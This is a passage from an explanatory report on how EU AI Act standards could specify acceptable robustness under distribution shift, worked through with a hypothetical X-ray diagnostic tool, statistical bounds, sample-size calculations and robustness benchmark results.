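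Tamponi and colleagues propose several layers to fill that gap. General standards would supply shared principles, terminology and minimum requirements for evidence. Standards for each domain would list the changes that matter there, their causes and possible remedies. The European standards organisations would maintain a repository of recommended tests, and providers could contribute methods and experience to it. The repository would also point to suitable benchmarks and regulatory sandboxes (test environments that national authorities supervise).

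For the X-ray tool, the general layer might require a robustness claim, and a chest-imaging standard might list new scanners, portable equipment and changes in how common pneumonia is. The repository could then recommend a set of test images, and a sandbox could let the company try the tool in conditions close to a working hospital's.

The repository is meant to keep pace with technology better than a fixed standard, but companies could propose tests that their products already pass, so someone independent would need to vet the entries. A company would also need to know which version applied on the day it sold its tool. Tamponi and colleagues partly avoid these problems by making providers' contributions informative only, until the standards organisations update their official recommendations. However, this means the newest tests would have no legal force. They also call for an exhaustive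 list of possible changes in each domain, although they concede that identifying every risk is unrealistic.

Their layers narrow the choice of test more than the choice of pass mark. They cite Soler Garrido and colleagues, who also wrote the centre's brief, on the need for guidance on acceptable thresholds for particular uses. The two sides therefore agree that the acceptable loss depends on the use, but disagree about how much of this the standard itself should specify.

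### Faster drafting and closed meetings

In October 2025, with the standards already late, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to have them ready by the fourth quarter of 2026. Under the measures described in *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, a small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts, which the announcement does not identify. If a draft passed its public enquiry, CEN and CENELEC would skip the formal vote and deal with the comments in the next version.

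A small group is easier for well-funded companies to dominate than a committee with 195 eligible participants. CEN and CENELEC respond that the working groups can still make final comments on each draft, that the public enquiry remains open to all national members and stakeholders, and that the measures are temporary.

Skipping the vote carries a greater risk, because a harmonised standard has legal effect as soon as the Commission cites it. Suppose a draft let companies test robustness only on blurred copies of their own images, and hospitals objected during the enquiry. If the draft passed anyway, companies could rely on the weak test until the next version appeared. The draft of EN 18286 failed its enquiry, so the committee could not skip the formal vote and worked through the comments before holding it. If the draft had narrowly passed, the committee could have left all 1,288 comments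 for the next version.

Outsiders have few ways to check how the committee handles such objections. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter from the Ombudsman of April 2026, records the group's complaint that the public could not see JTC 21's agendas, minutes or list of members. The group wanted rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups. According to an earlier letter from the Ombudsman, the Commission had told the group that data protection and copyright prevented wider sharing of the minutes.

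In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing finished harmonised standards, but it did not rule on the papers from their drafting. With access to a finished standard, a hospital could read the test that an X-ray tool had passed, but it would not learn from the standard whether manufacturers had argued for an easier test.

The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* reports that the inquiry ended on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. Two days later, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, nevertheless asked the Commission to get the organisations writing the standards to be more open. Published minutes could show whether the Commission sent back the robustness draft in 2026 and what it wanted changed.

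## Why acceptable performance under shift is hard to specify

Even with faster drafting and open meetings, the standards committee would face a partly mathematical problem. Reasonable people can reach opposite verdicts on the X-ray tool if they choose different conditions, metrics, pass marks and amounts of evidence.

### Average error and worst-case error

A distribution, written P, describes how often each kind of case occurs at a hospital. A case here is an image together with its correct diagnosis. Give the tool a loss of 1 for each wrong answer and 0 for each right one. Its expected error on P is the average loss, which is the share of answers it would get wrong in the long run:

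R(P) = E_P[loss].

A robustness claim covers a set of distributions, U, and the relevant figure is the largest expected error anywhere in that set:

R_worst(U) = max R(Q) over all Q in U.

Suppose the tool gets 4% of images from fixed X-ray machines wrong and 14% of images from portable machines, which staff wheel to patients who are too ill to move. If a share q of a hospital's images comes from portable machines, the overall error is

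R = 4% × (1 − q) + 14% × q.

At a hospital with 90% fixed and 10% portable images, this is 3.6% + 1.4% = 5%. At a hospital with half of each, it is 2% + 7% = 9%. The tool is the same, and it performs the same on each type of machine at both hospitals, so the totals differ only because the mix of images does.

The worst-case error depends on which hospitals the claim covers. If U includes only hospitals with up to 20% portable images, the worst error is 6%. If U includes every possible mix, it is 14%, because the error rises linearly with q, the share of portable images, and peaks when all the images are portable. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) uses the same fact for any number of groups: the worst error over all mixtures equals the error in the worst group. This makes worst-group testing practical, since two measurements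 cover every possible mix of fixed and portable machines, though they don't cover a third type of machine.

A limit of 10% therefore settles very little until U is chosen. The same tool passes if U stops at 20% portable images and fails if it includes every mix. Choosing U also involves judging which shifts are plausible. For example, *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) describes a search for the patient ages on which a real diagnostic model would do worst.

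The resulting age mix differed substantially from the one in the data, so a regulator would have to judge whether any real hospital has a similar mix of patients.

### Why no guarantee covers every shift

Regulators could try to avoid choosing U by requiring a tool to perform acceptably under any shift, but no developer could show that its tool does. Suppose images at a new hospital contain a kind of shadow that never appeared in images from the developer's original hospitals. The shadow might be pneumonia or a harmless scar. The developer has diagnosed images from the original hospitals and undiagnosed images from the new one, and these look the same in either case, so whichever answer the tool gives, there is a possible hospital where it is wrong.

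Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, prove more general results for developers who have no diagnosed cases from the new setting. They consider three assumptions:

- The inputs in the two settings are similar.
- Some available model does well in both settings.
- The same input has the same correct answer in both settings, or the same chance of each answer.

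If either of the first two assumptions fails, the others are not enough to guarantee success. The third, covariate shift, is popular among researchers but weak. It can hold in the shadow example, but it doesn't help there because the company has never seen a diagnosed case.

A common remedy is to give more weight to old images that resemble the new hospital's. The same work shows that this can greatly improve results on one task and badly damage them on another, even when the two tasks look identical in all the data available beforehand.

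Guarantees become possible once a developer accepts some assumptions. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove that

new error ≤ old error + d₁ + labelling difference.

Here d₁ is twice the largest gap between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same event. The last term measures how much the correct answers differ between the settings.

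This bound can be correct but useless. Suppose the share of portable images rises from 10% to 50%, the correct diagnosis for each image stays the same, and the type of machine is always recognisable from the image. The largest gap in probability is 0.4, so d₁ is 0.8 and the bound on the new error is 5% + 80% = 85%, while the actual error is 9%. Developers also can't estimate d₁ accurately from a finite sample without further assumptions.

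A second bound in the same paper replaces d₁ with a narrower measure, which counts only differences that could affect the type of model in use. Developers can approximate this measure without any diagnoses by training a classifier to tell old images from new ones. However, the bound also includes λ, the lowest combined error that any single model of that type can achieve across both settings. Measuring λ requires diagnosed cases from the new hospital. Without them, the company has to assume that λ is small, and the regulator has to decide whether to accept that assumption.

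### Four kinds of pass mark

Once the test conditions are settled, the pass mark can still take several forms. Suppose two more companies offer X-ray tools. Tool A is the one described above. Tool B performs more consistently than tool A across the two types of machine, and tool C performs poorly on both.

| | Tool A | Tool B | Tool C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on fixed machines | 4% | 6% | 12% |
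| Error on portable machines | 14% | 8% | 13% |
| **Average:** at most 6% error with 10% portable images | 5.0%, pass | 6.2%, fail | 12.1%, fail |
| **Worst group:** at most 10% error on either machine | 14%, fail | 8%, pass | 13%, fail |
| **Maximum drop:** at most 5 points worse on portable machines | 10 points, fail | 2 points, pass | 1 point, pass |
| **Absolute floor:** at least 90% correct at every hospital, with up to half the images portable | 91%, pass | 93%, pass | 87.5%, fail |

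Tool A has the better average because nine in ten images come from the machines it handles well. The average is a sensible basis for a purchase if the mix of machines will stay the same, but it gives little protection to patients imaged on portable machines.

Tool C meets a maximum-drop requirement even though it is the least accurate of the three on fixed machines. The requirement can also reward a company for making its product worse. If the maker of tool A raised its error on fixed machines from 4% to 10%, the drop would shrink from ten points to four and the tool would pass, although no patient would be better off.

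The absolute floor avoids this problem, since a company cannot meet it by lowering its starting point. But a hospital's total can meet the floor even when the tool performs poorly on one group within the hospital, as happens with tool A. Applying the floor separately to each type of machine turns it into a worst-group limit.

A worst-group limit gives the strongest protection of the four, but it needs enough test cases in every group, and one difficult group can keep a useful tool off the market. For tool A, a regulator could deal with the second problem by permitting its use only on fixed machines, where it is the most accurate of the three tools.

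### How the metric changes the verdict

So far, every wrong answer has counted equally. A regulator might instead look at sensitivity and at specificity, the share of patients without pneumonia whom the tool correctly leaves unflagged. Radiologists may care more about the share of flags that are correct, which Bujang (2023), in *An Elaboration on Sample Size Planning*, calls the positive predictive value. It depends on prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease:

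share of flags correct = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)].

Suppose sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. At a prevalence of 10%, the share of positive results that are correct is 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.09) = 50%. At a prevalence of 2%, it is 0.018 ÷ (0.018 + 0.098), or about 16%.

| | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% |
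| Specificity | 90% | 90% |
| Share of all answers correct | 90% | 90% |
| Share of flags correct | 50% | 16% |
| Share of unflagged patients without pneumonia | 98.8% | 99.8% |

Depending on the metric, the move to the second hospital leaves performance unchanged, cuts it by two-thirds or slightly improves it. If at least 40% of flags had to be correct, the tool would fail at the second hospital even though it handles each kind of patient as before. Sensitivity and specificity are better measures of the tool itself, while the share of correct flags helps show whether a particular hospital should use it. The example assumes that sensitivity stays constant, but it may not if the second hospital sees milder cases.

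### How many test cases a claim needs

Some failures are serious enough that a regulator may want strong evidence that they are rare. Suppose the company wants to show that its software fails to process fewer than 0.1% of images from a particular scanner. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 5% when p is 0.1%:

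0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995.

The company therefore needs about 3,000 tests without a failure, or roughly 4,740 if one test fails. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives surgeons a shortcut for the zero-failure calculation. After n operations without a complication, the upper 95% limit on the risk is about 3/n. The company would need to repeat the tests for each condition, so five scanners would require about 15,000 failure-free tests. If it also had to show the result for four patient groups on each scanner, it would need about 60,000.

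Sensitivity is more expensive to measure because only patients with pneumonia count. Malhotra and Indrayan (2010), in *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity*, use a standard formula, in which S is the expected sensitivity, L is the margin of error and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence:

positive cases needed = 1.96² × S × (1 − S) ÷ L².

For a sensitivity of 90% and a margin of five percentage points, this gives 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 138.3, or 139 cases. If 5% of patients have pneumonia, the company needs about 139 ÷ 0.05 = 2,780 images to find them. Halving the margin quadruples the number, to 554 cases and about 11,000 images. The formula is an approximation. Bujang's exact method gives 158 positive cases, from 395 patients at a prevalence of 40%. *G6PD testing in support of treatment and elimination of malaria* lists the same figure for a blood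 test. To find 158 cases at a prevalence of 5%, the company would need 3,160 images.

Rare conditions make the problem worse. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* describes a study of a test for several respiratory infections. The study assumed the same sensitivity and margin and an average prevalence of 10%, for which the formula gives 1,383 participants. But some infections were rarer than average, so the researchers planned to add stored and artificially prepared samples. An X-ray company could also collect known pneumonia cases, but it would have to show that they resembled the cases a hospital normally sees.

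An observed sensitivity of 90% with a margin of five points also doesn't prove that a tool meets a floor of 90%. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many cases a developer needs to have a good chance of proving that a system exceeds a target. The paper studies the precision of systems that may decline to answer, but the same arithmetic applies to sensitivity if pneumonia cases replace answered cases.

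| True sensitivity | Hospitals, each with its own guarantee | Pneumonia cases needed at each | Images needed at each, at 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 | 179 | 3,580 |
| 95% | 50 | 450 | 9,000 |
| 91% | 50 | 13,407 | 268,140 |

With these numbers, there is an 80% chance of proving at each hospital that the tool exceeds the floor, and at most a 5% chance overall of any false guarantee. In the first row, the tool can miss no more than 11 of the 179 cases, so it must score about 94% to prove that it exceeds 90%. The number of hospitals matters much less than how close the tool is to the floor. A tool with a true sensitivity of 91% at every hospital meets the floor, but its maker could hardly ever prove that for each hospital separately.

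A regulator could respond by approving only tools that perform well above the minimum, by accepting less certainty or by pooling similar hospitals. But a pooled average can again hide poor performance at individual hospitals. Priye and colleagues recommend keeping legally defined or fairness-sensitive groups separate, or specifying in advance which groups a developer may combine.

All these calculations assume that the cases are independent and drawn at random from the condition the claim covers. Suppose the tool had no failures on 3,000 images, but the images came from 300 patients, each X-rayed ten times, and the tool always treated images of the same patient alike. The company would effectively have 300 tests, and the upper limit on the failure rate would be 1% instead of 0.1%. The reference diagnoses must also be correct, the tool must not change during the test, and the company must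 choose the pass mark and conditions before it sees the results.

### Training for the worst case, and what it costs

Developers can build the worst-case idea into training. In distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), they choose the model with the lowest worst-case error over U, instead of the lowest average error on the training data:

choose the model that minimises max R(Q) over all Q in U.

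The choice between tools A and B depends on U. If U includes every mix of machines, DRO selects tool B, whose worst error is 8%, compared with 14% for tool A. If U includes only mixes in which portable machines produce at most 20% of images, DRO selects tool A, whose worst error is 6.0%, compared with 6.4% for tool B. The tools have the same error rate when a quarter of the images come from portable machines.

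Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the approach to a 1958 study of how much stock a seller should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Sets of distributions defined by such figures always include some implausible ones, because very different distributions can share the same mean and variance. Many researchers now use the set of all distributions within a chosen distance of the training data. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling* (2025) proposes that a good set should include kinds of cases missing from the original data, stay realistic and keep the calculation manageable. These aims conflict, since a set wide enough to include unfamiliar scanners may also include images that no scanner would produce.

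Widening U protects a model against more shifts, but can make it perform worse in the setting that actually occurs. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) derives an upper bound on how much worse a DRO model does in the new setting than the best model for that setting. One part of the bound shrinks as U widens, and reaches zero once U includes the new distribution. Another part, the penalty for caution, grows as U widens. After the first part reaches zero, widening U further increases the penalty without any benefit in the new setting.

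Li and colleagues compare DRO with robust satisficing, in which the developer sets a baseline error, τ, instead of the size of U. The method looks for a model whose error rises above τ as slowly as possible as conditions move away from the training data:

R(Q) ≤ τ + k × distance between Q and the training distribution,

with k as small as possible. They find that DRO has the advantage when developers know the size of a shift but not its direction. Robust satisficing can do better when they know the direction but greatly underestimate the size, for instance if hospitals are buying far more portable machines than the company expected. When developers know nothing about the shift, neither method is reliable.

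A model can become much more accurate in its worst group while losing little average accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues trained image classifiers to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds, using pictures in which most waterbirds appeared against water. A conventional model was right 97.3% of the time on average but only 60.0% of the time in its worst group. A model trained with distributionally robust optimization (DRO) and a strong penalty on model complexity was right 96.6% of the time on average and 84.6% in its worst group. The penalty was essential in a similar task with celebrity faces, where DRO without it achieved a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%, the same as a conventional model.

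This success depended on knowing the groups in advance. *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (Blanchet, Cui and colleagues, 2024) cites several empirical studies in which methods designed for distribution shift, including DRO, performed considerably worse in real-world scenarios.

The trade-off matters for the AI Act because, as Roth and colleagues argue, the law rests on an unstated assumption that changing a system to meet one specification will not harm its overall performance. A regulator could check that assumption by requiring results on both ordinary and shifted cases.

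Auditors can apply the same worst-case calculation to fairness. *From Fragile to Certified* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) proposes certifying the largest gap between groups over all distributions within a chosen distance of the test data. An audit of the X-ray tool could then cover plausible changes in the patient population as well as the patients in the sample, but the auditor would still have to choose the distance.

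### Measuring the smallest harmful shift

Stability measures reverse the calculation. Instead of fixing the shift and finding the worst error, an analyst fixes the unacceptable error and finds the smallest shift that would cause it. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, define the stability of a system at a limit y as

I_y(P) = the smallest D(Q‖P) for which R(Q) ≥ y.

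D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. If only the mix of machines can change, D is the sum of q × ln(q ÷ p) over the machine types, where p is a type's old share of images and q is its new share.

Suppose the error limit is 8%, and 10% of images are currently portable. Tool A reaches the limit when 40% of images are portable, which gives D = 0.6 × ln(0.6 ÷ 0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 ÷ 0.1) ≈ 0.31. Tool B reaches it only when all images are portable, which gives D = ln(1 ÷ 0.1) ≈ 2.30. Tool B is therefore much more stable at this limit.

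Namkoong and colleagues argue that analysts find it easier to name a tolerable error than a plausible size of shift. Starting from a tolerable error suits regulation because a medical authority can discuss how many missed pneumonias are acceptable without knowing about statistical distances. A hospital can also easily understand a warning that tool A becomes unacceptable once 40% of its images are portable. But someone still has to judge whether the hospital might reach 40%, so the process still ends with a choice of U.

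The measure can also reveal differences that an average hides. Namkoong and colleagues trained two models on 2015 data to predict who was using health care. The models had nearly identical average accuracy that year, but their accuracy diverged widely in later years.

This version of stability can't be used to assess a new scanner that produces unfamiliar images, because the divergence is infinite if the new distribution contains anything that could not occur in the old one. Estimates also become less reliable when the limit is far above the current error, because they then depend on the rare cases where the tool does worst.

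Blanchet and colleagues extend the idea to altered images as well as altered proportions, and their version can use an error rate directly as the limit. The analyst has to decide how to weigh the two kinds of change against each other, for example how much blur should count the same as a rise of ten percentage points in the share of portable images, and there may be no objective way to decide. The version they present also assumes the diagnoses are correct, so it doesn't cover a hospital with a different labelling policy. For neural networks, finding the most harmful altered images is also a hard computing problem.

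### What mathematical certificates assume

A certificate is a mathematical guarantee about a system's behaviour. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) distinguishes several kinds, which rest on different assumptions.

*Lipschitz certificates* are formal proofs, like the earlier one for two brightness values, based on a limit on how fast a model's score can change. The guarantee is certain, but developers must know that limit. *Randomised smoothing* runs the classifier on many noisy copies of an image and uses the most common answer. This gives a guarantee that holds with high probability, but only for the smoothed classifier, not the original.

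Neither kind of certificate gives much assurance about a new scanner unless the scanner's effects fit the chosen measure of distance. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a way to certify against more natural changes. Developers train a generative model to imitate a shift, such as a change in image quality, and then verify the classifier against the images that model can produce. So far this works only for networks smaller than the popular ones, and the certificate covers the real shift only to the extent that the generative model imitates it accurately.

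*Conformal prediction* lets a system return a set of possible answers that includes the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. It works with any model and any distribution, provided the new cases and the cases used to calibrate the system are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. For example, cases drawn at random from the same hospital are exchangeable.

A shift weakens that guarantee. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves that if no event's probability changes by more than ρ, a guarantee of 1 − α falls to no less than 1 − α − ρ. With ρ = 0.03, a 95% guarantee becomes 92%. But if portable images rise from 10% to 50%, ρ can be as high as 0.40, and the guarantee falls to 55%. Developers can allow for shift in advance. In tests on artificially corrupted photographs, *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction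 and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) found that the standard method failed under every shift. Methods that allowed for shift did better, but any fixed allowance was eventually too small, and a larger one made the sets of answers longer and less useful.

A certificate can mislead if its users forget these assumptions. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) tested certificates for a question-answering system calibrated on one collection of texts and then used on news articles. In one of two set-ups, a simple method almost always certified an error of at most 10%, although the actual error was about 28%. But breaking the assumptions doesn't always cause failure. In *CARE* (2026), a study of software that summarises medical records, thresholds set on one dataset kept violations within a 15% limit in 19 of 20 transfers to another, and the exception reached 15.5%. The formal guarantee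 did not apply to any of these transfers, and the thresholds held largely because violations had started well below the limit.

Recalibrating on new data can restore a guarantee, but the system may then answer fewer cases. In a system that sorts users' requests, Priye and colleagues changed which answers were correct but kept the inputs the same. With a 5% change, recalibrating on new labelled data restored precision to 91% but roughly halved the share of requests the system answered. With a 10% change, the recalibrated system answered none.

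*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) therefore recommends reporting how many cases a system answers alongside how often it exceeds its error limit. An X-ray tool that referred every image to a radiologist would never exceed the limit, but it would not save any time.

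## What controlled tests of robustness show

A certificate covers only the changes that fit its assumptions, so regulators will depend mostly on test results. Many test results come from benchmarks, which are shared sets of test cases with fixed answers and scoring rules. If benchmark scores could serve as regulatory evidence, a regulator could compare every company's X-ray tool on the same images, and no company could pick the test that suited it best. This would work only if tools that score well on the benchmark also perform well in hospitals.

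### How researchers change the conditions

Researchers can test robustness by altering existing cases, for example by blurring an X-ray. This takes few resources, and they still know the correct answer and can increase the blur step by step. But the alterations may not resemble anything that happens in a hospital.

Researchers can instead collect new cases from another site or a later year, which contain changes that nobody thought to simulate. However, each case needs a confirmed answer, and the cause of a drop in performance can be hard to identify.

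A test can also use deliberate attacks, and its result then depends on how hard the attacker tries. In *Never compromise with vulnerabilities*, a survey of more than 300 works, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that defences designed for fixed attacks often do worse against attackers who adapt. They recommend reporting performance on ordinary inputs alongside performance under attack.

### Corrupted photographs

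*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a widely used test of the first kind. It applies 15 corruptions, including noise, motion blur, snow, fog and pixelation, to photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Each corruption has five levels of severity. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested classifiers that had trained only on clean photographs.

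Fog usually hides more of an object than a change in brightness does, so the researchers scaled each result by the errors of AlexNet, a classifier from 2012:

corruption error = classifier's total error over the five levels ÷ AlexNet's total error over the five levels.

They averaged this figure over the 15 corruptions. A second measure uses the *increase* in error over clean photographs instead of the error itself. Suppose fog raises AlexNet's error from 40% to 80% and a newer classifier's error from 20% to 65%. The newer classifier's corruption error is 65 ÷ 80, or 81%, because it makes fewer errors in fog than AlexNet. But its relative figure is 45 ÷ 40, or 113%, because fog reduces its accuracy more.

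| Classifier | Error on clean photographs | Corruption error | Relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 105.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4% | 92.8% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2% | 88.6% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2% | 80.1% |

Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness had barely changed between AlexNet and ResNet, and that the newer classifiers did better on corrupted photographs mainly because they were more accurate in general. Some later designs improved both accuracy and robustness. DenseNet-121 made more errors than ResNet-50 on clean photographs but fewer on corrupted ones, so a buyer comparing only accuracy on clean photographs would have chosen the worse classifier for poor conditions.

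The final score is an average, so a classifier could fail badly in fog and make up for it on the other 14 corruptions.

The score also means little if developers train on the test corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged this, asked anyone who did it to say so, and supplied four other corruptions to use during development. Earlier researchers had found that training a model on one type of blur was not enough to make it handle other types.

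### Do the results carry over to real photographs?

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 classifiers in 213 settings. These included artificial corruptions and attacks, as well as unmodified photographs that other researchers had collected in new ways. One set of photographs, ImageNetV2, was an attempt to reproduce the original ImageNet test with new images. All the ordinary classifiers did worse on it than on the original, although people do about equally well on both.

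Among these ordinary classifiers, accuracy on the original test predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. When the researchers plotted one against the other on suitably scaled axes, the points fell along a straight line. They therefore counted a classifier as unusually robust only if it beat the line:

effective robustness = accuracy on new data − accuracy the line predicts.

If the line predicts 68% accuracy for a classifier that achieves 71%, the classifier's effective robustness is three percentage points. Subtracting the predicted accuracy stops a developer from presenting a general gain in accuracy as a gain in robustness.

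Taori and colleagues then checked whether classifiers with high effective robustness on artificial tests also had it on ImageNetV2. The correlation was 0.24 for corruptions and −0.05 for attacks, where 1 is a perfect linear relation and 0 is none. Some single corruptions, such as Gaussian blur, predicted effective robustness on ImageNetV2 better than the average of all corruptions did. But classifiers trained on blurred photographs gained little on real ones.

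Training on larger and more varied datasets helped most, though not reliably. In the best case, it reduced the loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 percentage points. Another classifier gained nothing from training on about 300 times the usual amount of data.

### Data from new hospitals, regions and users

Results on artificial and natural tests are only weakly linked, which is a reason to test on real changes directly. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten datasets for this purpose in *WILDS*, working with specialists in the relevant fields. Five of their results are below.

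| Task | Change | Comparison score | Score after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours in tissue slides | New hospital | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Detecting heads of wheat | Europe to North America | 63.3% | 49.6% |
| Classifying land use from satellites | Later years, worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% |
| Recognising toxic comments | All comments to worst group | 92.2% | 56.0% |
| Completing computer code | New software projects | 75.4% | 67.9% |

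A model may score lower in a new setting simply because the setting is harder. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, which makes the heads difficult for any model to tell apart. For wheat and satellite images, the researchers accounted for this by training a second model on data that included the new setting and testing both models there. The gap between their scores reflects what the first model had not learned, rather than the difficulty of the images. A regulator could ask the X-ray company for a similar comparison before blaming the tool for a lower score at a new hospital.

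These drops are not typical of AI systems in general, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets on which performance fell sharply. They left out others where a real-world change had no appreciable effect, including object recognition for driving in different locations. The benchmark shows that large losses happen under realistic conditions, but regulators can't use it to estimate how common they are.

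Methods designed to improve robustness seldom helped. One of them lowered accuracy in detecting tumours at the new hospital from 70.3% to 59.5%. The clearest success was distributionally robust training for detecting toxic comments, which raised accuracy in the worst-performing group from 56.0% to 70.0%. The groups in that test were known in advance, whereas the new hospital was absent from the training data.

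### Models that tie in testing and diverge in use

Training a model involves random choices, such as its starting values, which can greatly affect its performance in new conditions even when they make no visible difference in the original ones. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 with the same data and procedure, changing only the random seed. On the standard test, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated photographs, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's result on the standard test gave little indication of how it would do on the pixelated photographs.

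The researchers repeated the experiment with ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease. The versions differed more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. Some of this difference could be due to chance, because small samples vary more and there were only 287 images from the new camera, compared with 3,712 in the standard test. A statistical test suggested that chance did not fully explain the difference. The evidence was weaker for a skin-condition model, where chance could account for most of the extra variation between skin types.

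A test result therefore applies only to the exact version of the system tested. If the X-ray company retrained its tool on the same images and got the same sensitivity at the original three hospitals, the new version could still do worse on an unfamiliar scanner. The company could also take advantage of this variation by training several versions and keeping the one that did best on unfamiliar images. It would then need new images for the final test, since the chosen version may have done best partly by luck.

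### When accuracy on familiar data predicts accuracy on new data

*Data Curation Matters* (2025) explains that anyone who knows the straight line that Taori and colleagues found can use a model's accuracy on familiar data to predict its accuracy on new data. If the line held everywhere, a regulator could skip most tests at new hospitals, which would make regulation much cheaper.

The line may partly reflect which benchmarks researchers used. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that many popular benchmarks lack the kind of change that would expose a model's reliance on misleading clues. In an example from Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, cows usually appear on grass and camels on sand, so a model could rely on the background to tell them apart.

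Suppose one model identifies animals only by the background, and another identifies them by shape and is right 85% of the time. If 95% of the animals in the familiar photographs stand on their usual background, the background model is right 95% of the time. It is also more accurate than the shape model on new photographs where 90% of the animals are on their usual background. But where only 10% are, its accuracy falls to 10%. Accuracy on familiar photographs therefore predicts which model will do better on new photographs only as long as the same clues keep working.

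Averages can also hide groups of examples for which the prediction fails. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched widely used benchmarks for groups of similar examples that did not follow the line, and found some. Because they looked specifically for such groups, their result does not show how often a hospital would encounter one of these failures.

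*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) examines what happens when data come from several sources and the mix of correct answers in each source changes. This could happen if a hospital that had supplied most of a company's pneumonia images started sending mainly images of healthy patients. Across five training runs, the size of the change reliably predicted worst-group accuracy afterwards, but worst-group accuracy on familiar data did not. Five runs is a small number, but the finding favours measuring a tool at several sizes of change over extrapolating from its original score.

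Another shortcut is to estimate a model's accuracy on new cases without a diagnosis from its own outputs, such as its confidence. According to *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026), these estimates become increasingly unreliable under distribution shift because the shift also biases the outputs. The paper proposes drawing on a second, more general model. For the X-ray tool, such an estimate could help decide which hospitals to check first, but the check would still need diagnosed cases.

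### Benchmarks that wear out or contain errors

ImageNet-C worked as a test of unfamiliar conditions because the classifiers of 2019 had trained on clean photographs. *LAION-C* (2025) points out that models now learn from huge collections of web images, which already include blur and compression faults. Recent models score close to the maximum on the older tests, but it is unclear whether they handle new conditions better or had already seen these ones in training. The replacement benchmark uses six artificial distortions designed to be unfamiliar even to web-trained models, and these were difficult for versions of Gemini and GPT-4o.

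Whether this familiarity matters depends on the claim. If a tool trained on blurred X-rays scores well on other blurred X-rays, the company can use that score as evidence that the tool can handle blurred X-rays, but not that it can handle a kind of image it has never seen.

Benchmarks with real photographs or drawings have a similar problem. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) found that the supposedly different settings in standard benchmarks were not well separated. It also found that the tests were too easy for large models, possibly because the models had already trained on the test images. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025) ask whether recent gains come from better methods or just from better starting models.

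Tests built from one model's mistakes can become obsolete even faster. Taori and colleagues describe a language test on which the best model scored 59% at publication, compared with 85% for a human expert. Two months later, a new model scored 86%. A law that named a particular benchmark could be out of date before it took effect.

The answer key may also be wrong. *SALUS* (2026) describes an automated audit of two benchmarks that ask a system to turn a question into a database query. Since the audit itself makes mistakes, the researchers checked it against 200 hand-labelled tasks from each benchmark and corrected the result:

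true error rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

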